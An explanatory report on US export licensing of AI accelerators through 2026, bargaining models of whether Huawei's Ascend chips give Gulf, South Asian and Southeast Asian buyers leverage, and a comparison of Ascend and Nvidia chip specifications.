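# Importer bargaining power and Chinese AI accelerators as an alternative to US chips

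## What does the United States ask of countries that buy its AI chips?

An accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, which mostly involves doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the accelerators in most of the world's AI data centres, and AMD is its main American rival. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs a competing line called Ascend. A country that wants to train its own models or rent computing power to others needs a source of accelerators, and a large data centre can hold tens of thousands of them.

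Most countries get their AI chips from American companies, and the US government has a say in the sale. It may require a licence, which may oblige the buyer to report who uses the chips, turn away certain customers or let inspectors in. Whether buyers in the Gulf, South Asia and Southeast Asia would accept such conditions depends partly on what the conditions are and partly on what else they could buy. US officials have changed their demands considerably over time, and for long periods they asked almost nothing of some of these countries.

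### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. The chipmaker TSMC makes most Nvidia accelerators in Taiwan, and many are shipped to buyers without entering the United States. US regulations still cover them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Chip designers and factories rely so heavily on American software and machines that practically every advanced accelerator qualifies. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS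 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On similar grounds, BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break US law.

The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single country. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that a transfer includes a change in end use or end user. A chip in Malaysia can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack, if its owner starts using it for a different kind of customer.

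Where the regulations require a licence, the company making the shipment normally applies for it. The application names the item, the destination, the end user and the intended use. BIS then decides under a published review policy, which may set a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. It can attach conditions to an approval. The buyer's contract with the seller includes those conditions, and the buyer knows it may lose the next shipment if it breaches them.

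In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register notice include a cap on shipments of each product to China and Macau, set at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

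Some sales that would normally require a licence can go ahead without an individual one. A licence exception allows a shipment that meets set terms. Under the Validated End-User programme, BIS vets a buyer once, and exporters may then ship to that buyer without applying each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, with the stated aim of building "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips.

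US law treats individual licences as confidential, so outsiders learn about the terms of a particular deal mostly from company statements, government announcements and press reports. The information they get is rarely complete.

### From paperwork to the chip itself

The lightest condition is a written promise about who will use the chips and for what. In May 2025, BIS encouraged sellers to collect such promises, and Akin Gump reports that a customer's unwillingness to answer may count as a red flag for diversion, which means that chips, or access to them, go to a user the licence did not allow. An honest buyer can easily make such a promise, but it is little proof of how the chips will be used.

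Customer screening is more demanding, because a data centre operator must find out who its clients are, sometimes including who owns them, and refuse some of them. A company that rents out computing power can lose revenue as a result. Reporting and inspection are more demanding still. The operator, or the exporter that supplied it, reports regularly to the US government, and under the Validated End-User programme American officials may visit the site.

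The United States can also make chips easier to obtain when an American company runs the data centre. The host country then has the buildings and pays for the electricity but does not control the data centre. The United States can ask a buyer to keep Chinese equipment out, as G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to do around the time Microsoft invested in it in 2024. It can also tie access to chips to investment in the United States. In May 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres there at least as large as the ones it builds at home.

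The strictest conditions would be safeguards built into the chip. Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually by measuring the delay of signals to trusted servers. Remote disablement would let someone other than the owner switch a chip off or degrade its performance. No US rule in force in early December 2026 requires either, though bills in Congress would add chip-level requirements. An individual licence could in principle require one of these safeguards, and outsiders might not learn of it because licences are confidential.

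These conditions are ordered by how much they intrude on the buyer's affairs, which differs from their order by cost. A location check might cost almost nothing, yet it puts a permanent form of foreign monitoring inside the buyer's machines. A promise to invest in America can cost billions of dollars without reducing the buyer's control over those machines.

### The 2023 licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

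The United States began restricting advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to many more countries, so that it covered most members of three BIS country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise other concerns, and the requirement now applied to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies, as well as Vietnam and Pakistan. It did not apply to India, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia.

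The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a firm headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips were going to another country, such as Malaysia.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration replaced this patchwork with a worldwide plan. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models (the learned numbers that make up a model). It required a licence for every destination by default and set out who was exempt.

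The top group consisted of 18 allies and partners, which could receive chips under a licence exception, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A legal summary on JD Supra lists Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom among them. The list leaves out every state in the Gulf, South Asia and Southeast Asia, including India and Singapore. For certain transactions, even recipients in the top group had to certify that they would not pass the chips on outside the group or rent out access to them there. For large orders, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment.

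Arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier, and the remaining countries were in the middle. The rule capped each middle-tier country at about 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the regulatory measure of chip power) for 2025 to 2027. That was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and large operators could avoid it by becoming validated end users. "Universal" status, open to companies from the United States and certain allied countries, let an operator build data centres in many countries on a single authorisation, while "National" status covered one country at a time.

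The plan would have capped what Malaysia, India or the UAE could buy and favoured American cloud companies over local ones in those countries. Industry and several partner governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline for companies to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS's enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime.

### Which licences applied between May 2025 and November 2026?

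BIS did not formally remove the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. In the meantime, the regulations still required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, while officials enforced narrower requirements that they had not fully spelled out. The rule had also replaced parts of the 2023 text, so lawyers had reason to question whether the older requirements still applied.

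It is fairly clear that, in practice, chip sales to the Gulf states still needed US permission. Commerce kept authorising them deal by deal, including sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, and buyers and sellers acted as though they needed permission. Vietnam was in the same group of countries under the 2023 rule. The November 2026 rule put the older requirement for these country groups back into the text, a change Morrison Foerster describes as a restoration.

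Ordinary sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, by contrast, never required a licence under the 2023 rule. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required one, but the United States never enforced it. In early 2026, a Malaysian or Indian company with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips without any licence that depended on its location.

A Gulf buyer that took American chips in this period accepted terms set by Washington, so its purchase is some evidence of which terms it will tolerate. A purchase by a Malaysian or Indian operator is much weaker evidence, because the US government had asked almost nothing of it.

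Whether the 2023 license requirement still covered Chinese companies outside China was disputed. On Sunday, 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that it did. BIS presented the guidance as a clarification of existing law, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets it as closing an ambiguity that the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule had created. But a Reuters report carried in The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, describes an unsigned paper that had been circulating in Washington that weekend, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese firms had very likely been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips at scale through foreign subsidiaries.

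One industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips went this way, but a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence for such a large number. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because a separate letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get a licence for such sales. Both statements could be true if other sellers handled the chips. The guidance did not make data centres switch off chips they already had, and it did not stop suppliers from servicing them.

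BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy accelerators could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in a neighbouring country. The one notable exception came in May 2025, when BIS said that supplying chips to train models for Chinese-headquartered parties may need a licence if the supplier knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

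### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule aimed at the renting of AI chips, and it came into force three days later. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Comments close on 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change. Unusually, the rule was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the BIS press release (BIS, 2026).

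An executive order changed the official vocabulary, so BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the same chips using "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "AI".

The November rule controls the renting of computing power by requiring licences for the chips themselves. A licence is needed to ship or transfer an advanced chip when the party doing so knows that the chip will sit in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, because it has changed the end use of chips it already holds. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies run are exempt. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote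 Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access directly (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but the November rule does not depend on it.

The control applies to data centres anywhere, depending on where the customer has its headquarters. Johnson's article wrongly describes it as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

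"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's published figure for the H100 is about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second (without the shortcut called sparsity, which doubles the advertised number):

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

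The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second on the same basis:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

That is fewer than five of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells Blackwell systems. For comparison, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with nearly the same arithmetic speed. The threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. It is high enough for a start-up renting a few dozen chips but probably too low for a serious AI company. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips get faster.

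Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, which applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat concerns an operator's future orders more than its past conduct, and it will matter most to companies that plan to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so operators may also worry about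 those.

The rule's other main control now requires sellers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to a company are exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the shipper files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can thus keep filling a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company is still subject to the control on renting.

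India is not on the list. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to it after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

| Buyer or use | Late 2023 to May 2025 | May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states, Vietnam | Licence | Licence in practice, on an unsettled text | Licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia | No licence by destination | No licence by destination | Licence, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
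| India | No licence by destination | No licence by destination | No licence by destination |
| Chinese-headquartered firms outside China | Licence | Disputed until the guidance of 31 May 2026, then licence | Licence |
| Renting computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms | Generally free | Free, apart from known military or weapons uses | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP |

The rule also tightens the checks on foundries and packaging companies that make advanced chips for designers in countries facing a licence requirement. McGuire had complained in May that the guidance did not fix the foundries' duties.

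The United States puts pressure on host governments as well as companies. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. The companies and individuals involved could face temporary export bans or placement on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that sellers may not supply without a licence. A Southeast Asian government that had little to do with American chip licensing before November 2026 now has a reason to police its own data centres, even if it never signs an agreement with Washington.

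## When does a second supplier give a buyer bargaining power?

A Chinese supplier increases a buyer's bargaining power with the United States only if the buyer could reject the American terms and still do fairly well. In economics, a party's outside option is what it would get from its best alternative if it rejected a deal. For a data centre company in Malaysia, that might be a data centre using Ascend chips, or no data centre at all.

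### A condition the buyer can only accept or refuse

In the simplest case, the United States names a condition and the buyer says yes or no. The buyer accepts if

value of US chips − price − cost of the condition ≥ outside option

The cost of the condition includes compliance staff, lost customers, and whatever the buyer would pay to avoid foreign monitoring. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) calls an inequality of this kind a participation constraint. A supplier can demand no more than the slack in this constraint, because the buyer will decline anything beyond it.

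Suppose US chips are worth 100 to a buyer and cost 60, while Chinese chips are worth 55 and cost 40. The Chinese chips also carry an expected penalty of 10 because of BIS's legal warning about Ascend chips. The penalty would be 10 if, for example, buying them created a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth 100, such as access to later US chips.

Outside option: 55 − 40 − 10 = 5

Most costly condition the buyer accepts: 100 − 60 − 5 = 35

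Now suppose that the Chinese chips improve until they are worth 75, and that the expected penalty falls to 5.

Outside option: 75 − 40 − 5 = 30

Most costly condition the buyer accepts: 100 − 60 − 30 = 10

The buyer would accept a condition costing 20 in the first case and refuse it in the second. The Chinese chips are still worse than the American ones, and the buyer would choose the American ones if they came with no conditions. A rival product can therefore limit what the United States can demand long before it is as good as the American one.

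The numbers are invented, but the inequality shows what each side can change. The United States can lower the value of the buyer's outside option by punishing the use of Ascend chips more reliably, and China can raise it by subsidising them. If the American vendor cuts its price by 10, the buyer can tolerate a condition that costs it 10 more.

Clayton and colleagues point out that a threat to withhold an input works when the buyer has no close substitute, either for technical reasons or because one country controls the whole supply. Even an excellent Chinese chip would not help a buyer if nobody could order it in quantity, but the quantity may not have to be very large. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the entire supply. They compare controlling 95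 percent of an input with controlling 85 percent, and find that the extra 10 percent on the open market can be enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand pressure. Their measurements cover finance and manufacturing in general, so they do not show how close the United States is to controlling the entire supply of accelerators.

### When the two sides bargain

A small Malaysian operator facing a published BIS rule is roughly in the position just described. A government that can offer billions of dollars of investment may be able to negotiate the terms, and the effect of a better outside option then depends on how the negotiation works.

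Suppose that the chips worth 100 to the buyer cost the seller 30 to develop, make and deliver. A sale creates a surplus of 70, which the two sides divide through the price and the other terms. (This leaves out the security value that the US government places on a condition.) The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard way to predict the division in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In his solution, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without agreement. When payoffs are in money, each side receives its no-agreement payoff plus half of what remains. If the buyer's outside option of 5 is that payoff and the seller's is zero, the buyer gets

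5 + (70 − 5) ÷ 2 = 37.5

With an outside option of 45, it gets 57.5. Any improvement in the outside option raises the buyer's payoff, by half the improvement.

A different prediction comes from modelling the negotiation as a series of offers and counter-offers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, review this approach. The two sides take turns to propose a division, and delay costs both of them. Suppose that each side values money received one round later at 95 percent of its value today. The side making an offer must give the other at least what it could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. If the proposer's share is x, then

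70 − x = 0.95x, so x ≈ 35.9

The other side gets about 34.1, and as the rounds get shorter both shares approach 35.

Now suppose the buyer can end the talks after refusing an offer and take its outside option. If that option is worth 5, the seller can ignore it, because the buyer gets about 35 by staying. If it is worth 45, the buyer would leave, so the seller has to offer 45, but no more, because the buyer has no better alternative. An outside option therefore matters only if it is worth more than the buyer would get from bargaining without it, which is known as the outside option principle.

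| Buyer's outside option | Payoff if it can only accept or refuse | Payoff under the Nash solution | Payoff under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 45 | 45 | 57.5 | 45 |

In the first column of payoffs, the American side asks for everything it can get. In the earlier example, better Chinese chips and a smaller penalty raised the buyer's outside option from 5 to 30. That change increases the buyer's payoff by 25 if the offer is take-it-or-leave-it, by 12.5 under the Nash solution and by nothing under the outside option principle. People could agree on every fact about Ascend chips and still disagree about whether the chips give importers leverage, because they have different kinds of negotiation in mind.

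The right prediction depends partly on why the parties want to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare bargainers who dislike waiting with bargainers who fear that the talks will collapse. Both models lead to the Nash solution in the limit, but with different no-agreement payoffs. If an outside event such as a change of government could end the talks, the payoff is what the buyer would be left with afterwards, so even a poor outside option affects the outcome. If the parties' only concern is delay, the payoff is what the buyer earns while the talks go on, so a buyer with a working data centre is in a better position than one with an empty building.

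The division also depends on how patient each side is. When offers follow each other quickly, the buyer's share of the surplus is the seller's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A buyer that discounts the future at 20 percent a year, facing a seller that discounts it at 10 percent, gets a third of the 70, or about 23. An outside option of 30 would now be better than that share. A country in a hurry to build data centres gets worse terms, but a moderately good alternative helps it more than it would help a patient country.

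*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions in the laboratory. Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money by alternating offers, and one of them could leave for a fixed payment. The experimenters varied this payment because the predictions differ most clearly when it is worth having but less than half the sum. The outside option principle performed well against the conventional method, which adds half the remaining surplus to the outside option. This is decent evidence of how people behave when the rules are clear and both sides know the stakes. Governments negotiating over chips lack clear rules and shared knowledge of the stakes, and their talks can collapse for reasons unrelated to chips.

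### Can the buyer bluff?

A buyer's threat to turn to Huawei gives it bargaining power only if carrying out the threat would be in the buyer's interest after the seller had ignored it. In their review of bargaining models, Binmore and colleagues call any other threat "mere bombast." For example, a buyer with an outside option worth 5 would not give up a deal worth 35, so a seller that knows both values will not respond to the threat.

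Nash's paper assumes that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but US officials can only guess how well Ascend chips would suit a particular buyer or what price Huawei has quoted. A buyer can exploit this uncertainty by exaggerating how good its alternative is. It can also reduce the uncertainty by buying a trial cluster and adapting its software to run on it. Because a trial costs money, a buyer that doesn't intend to use the chips has less reason to run one. The trial also improves the alternative, because the buyer's engineers learn to use the chips.

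A small difference in when a party can leave can also decide whether an outside option has any effect. In the model above, a buyer can leave only after refusing an offer from the seller, so the seller always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a party can leave right after its own offer is refused, as in quick deals over the telephone. That party can present its offer as final. The variant has several equilibria, and the other side believes the ultimatum in only some of them.

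### The seller can walk away too

So far the seller has had no other customer. In practice, Nvidia can offer a chip that one buyer refuses to somebody else. If it could get 60 for the same chips elsewhere, its own outside option would be 60 − 30 = 30. The Nash solution would then give a buyer with an outside option of 5

5 + (70 − 5 − 30) ÷ 2 = 22.5

instead of 37.5. Under the outside option principle nothing changes yet, because 30 is less than the 35 that the seller gets anyway. If scarcity pushes the price elsewhere up to 80, the seller can make 50 from another customer, and the buyer is left with 20 under the principle and 12.5 under the Nash solution.

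Nvidia's recent results suggest it has plenty of other customers. Its revenue for the quarter ended 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia may be making more chips, so this growth does not prove that it is turning orders away. Still, a company growing this fast can probably replace most individual customers in Southeast Asia without much trouble.

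Xinhua also reports that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, is 74.8 percent. On chips sold for 60, those costs would be about 15. Nvidia could therefore afford a large discount to make up for an unwelcome condition. It has little reason to offer one while other customers will pay full price, so the margin would matter more in a glut.

The US government sets the conditions on chip sales, while Nvidia earns the profit and would usually prefer fewer conditions. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, observes that a good on which a foreign economy depends heavily may also be especially profitable for its exporters, so a government that uses it for leverage may face opposition at home. A buyer with a weak outside option can benefit from this if the vendor lobbies on its behalf. The vendor will lobby harder when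 it needs the sale, which again makes the buyer stronger when chips are plentiful.

Frieden also doubts that outsiders can infer a government's aims from what it says or does, because both may be bargaining tactics. A buyer may not know whether US officials would rather lose a sale to Huawei than drop a condition. The buyer's own government may also be divided. A country might gain 15 overall from accepting a reporting duty and still refuse it, if the data centre company gets the gain while the security service loses out and can block the deal. Frieden proposes linking the benefit to whoever holds the veto.

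Either government can also threaten a buyer over matters unrelated to chips. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a powerful country's leverage to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. For example, Commerce has mentioned import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. If refusing American terms would cost a country 10 in lost exports, its outside option is worth 10 less, even though the Chinese chips are just as good as before. China can make similar threats to a country that drops Huawei.

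### Buying from both

A buyer can use both suppliers, for example by training models on Nvidia chips and running a government chatbot on Ascend chips. In the earlier case, American chips alone leave the buyer with 40 and Chinese chips alone leave it with 30. Suppose that using both leaves it with 50.

What the American chips add: 50 − 30 = 20

What the Chinese chips add: 50 − 40 = 10

The buyer will now accept American conditions that reduce its benefit by up to 20, up from 10, because refusing means losing the benefit of the combination. But if the United States also insists that the buyer keep Chinese equipout out, as G42 agreed to do, that demand alone accounts for a loss of 10, which leaves only 10 for reporting, inspections and everything else. With a good Chinese alternative on offer, the United States may have to choose between exclusivity and stricter safeguards.

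*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this situation with two rival powers, the United States and China, and a group of countries that trade with both. Each power threatens to cut a country off and demands payments or changes in what it buys. If each demands everything its product adds, the buyer in the example keeps 50 − 20 − 10 = 20. If the two products did exactly the same jobs, using both would be worth no more than the 40 from American chips alone. The American chips would then add 10 and the Chinese chips nothing, so the buyer would keep 30. The buyer keeps more when the products are close substitutes because each supplier is easier to replace.

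Alternative suppliers also give each power a motive to weaken the other's product. In the model, the United States does this by restricting sales of components to China and pressing other countries to avoid Chinese technology. The rivalry can help the countries in the middle, because the two powers' demands partly cancel out and each tries to make its own products attractive. But if the United States succeeds in holding back the Chinese product, these countries are hurt because their alternative to the American product is worse. Neither power in the model can make its terms depend on whether a country accepts the other's offer, so the model is only a rough guide to a deal in which the United States demands exclusivity.

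### What if the United States changes the terms later?

A buyer that accepts a US condition today may face a harsher one after it has built the data centre and trained its staff on Nvidia's software. By then it has already spent that money, and switching to Ascend would cost more than it would have at the start. Even if the United States sincerely promised not to take advantage of this, it might have a reason to do so later, which economists call a commitment problem.

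The buyer can allow for the risk by subtracting the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the chance is 10 percent. If the installed chips would keep running and the buyer would lose only support and future orders, the loss might be 30, giving an expected loss of 3. If the United States could switch the chips off, the loss might be the full 100, giving an expected loss of 10. With the better Chinese alternative, the buyer would accept a loss of at most 10 from US conditions, so remote disablement would reach that limit by itself. A location check does not increase the loss in the same way, although the information it provides could make a cut-off more likely.

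In 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Reports linked the order to a way of bypassing the models' safety guardrails, which exposed dangerous hacking abilities. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. The order concerned models rather than chips and was partly lifted, but it gave buyers some reason to worry because it showed that the US government was willing to cut off foreign customers of an American AI product all at once.

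Buyers who expect this kind of pressure can prepare for it by subsidising a domestic alternative or limiting their use of the foreign product. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* presents a simple model of financial services in which every country ends up abandoning the dominant supplier. The dominant country loses its influence, and everyone loses the benefits of a shared system. The dominant country can do better by limiting its own power to make demands later, because more countries will then depend on it. Frieden describes the international institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitments of this type.

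For chips, a similar commitment might be a multi-year licence with written grounds for revocation and an independent body to settle disputes. It would make a given safeguard less burdensome for the buyer without weakening it. US export rules are not a promising basis for such a commitment at the moment, because BIS brought the November 2026 rule into force three days after filing it. China could also cut off its customers, and a careful buyer would subtract that risk from the value of the Chinese chips. The buyer's leverage comes from the difference between the risk of a US cutoff and the risk of a Chinese one.

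### How would anyone recognise real leverage?

In the alternating-offers model, the parties agree immediately and nobody uses the outside option, even when it determines the price. A buyer with leverage would therefore often get better terms and keep buying American chips. So the absence of a buyer that refuses American terms and fills a large data centre with Ascend chips instead is weaker evidence against leverage than it seems.

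The terms are therefore more informative. If an outside option matters, buyers with good access to Chinese chips should get lighter conditions or lower prices than similar buyers without it, and terms should improve after Chinese chips improve. Under the outside option principle, terms may not change until Chinese chips are good enough, so a lack of response to the early Ascend models would not show that the outside option is irrelevant.

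The US can also ease its export terms for reasons unrelated to Chinese competition. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, suited American companies that wanted the sales, whether or not Huawei could have made them. A concession given only to buyers who could actually have used Chinese chips would suggest that the alternative mattered, but outsiders will seldom be able to compare buyers this way because individual licences are confidential. They can more easily see whether a buyer has paid for a working Ascend cluster before negotiating, which is better evidence of an outside option than a minister's remark that the country could turn to other partners.

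## How good are the alternatives to US chips?

A buyer that rejected American conditions in late 2026 would most likely turn to Huawei. Huawei's newest accelerator does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and the company cannot make enough accelerators for its customers in China. These limits are less of an obstacle for a ministry that wants to run an existing model than for a company that wants to train a new one, because the ministry needs far fewer chips and less help from the chipmaker.

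### What one chip can do

Accelerators work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so chipmakers quote a separate speed for each bit length. Engineers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and often run them with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Lockwood, a supercomputer engineer, collected the Ascend specifications from Huawei's keynotes and technical papers. The 960's memory figures come from Huawei's 2025 roadmap, as Tom's Hardware reported it. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

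| Chip | On sale | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 780 | no native support | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | about 490 | about 920 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | about 550 | about 1,030 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | not announced | 2,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
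| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The B300, from the Blackwell generation, is the fairest comparison for a buyer placing an order now. It is more than four times as fast as the 950DT on 8-bit numbers and nearly seven times as fast on 4-bit ones.

Huawei's 910C is faster than its successor, the 950, at 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, notes that Huawei shrank the two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so the smaller ones probably let SMIC make more working chips. A buyer that trains models in 16-bit arithmetic would lose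 speed by moving from the 910C to the 950DT but gain some memory bandwidth.

Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 GB, so a single user could get at most

950PR: 1,600 ÷ 70 ≈ 23 tokens per second

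950DT: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

B300: 8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114 tokens per second

In practice, operators serve many users with each read, so total output is much higher. The B300 is only twice as fast as the 950DT at this stage, and Huawei's chips compare best on this kind of work. Reading the user's prompt, or prefill, needs more arithmetic and less bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower memory that Chinese factories could supply.

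A lower price could make up for some of the difference, but Huawei's prices have been rising. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which gives the two chips equal memory bandwidth per dollar. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, put the increase at 60 percent. At the price Reuters gives, the B300 offers nearly twice the bandwidth per dollar and about six times the 4-bit arithmetic. These prices are for customers in China, and Huawei or the Chinese government might subsidise a foreign buyer.

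Huawei's 960DT should roughly match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, with far more memory. Huawei plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and a second version, the 960PR, in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic speed to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Epoch AI appears to be comparing Rubin with Huawei's earlier 950, so the lead would be closer to nine times if the 960DT arrives on time.

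### Linking many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses optical links to connect 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. The system performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly twice the roughly 162 quadrillion of an Nvidia Blackwell rack, but it uses just over five times as many chips as the rack's 72.

The links between chips matter because large models are spread over many chips, which must keep exchanging results. A chip waiting for data does no useful work. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send 0.9 TB/s to the others at the same time. CloudMatrix offers 0.4 TB/s per chip but keeps that speed across all 384 chips.

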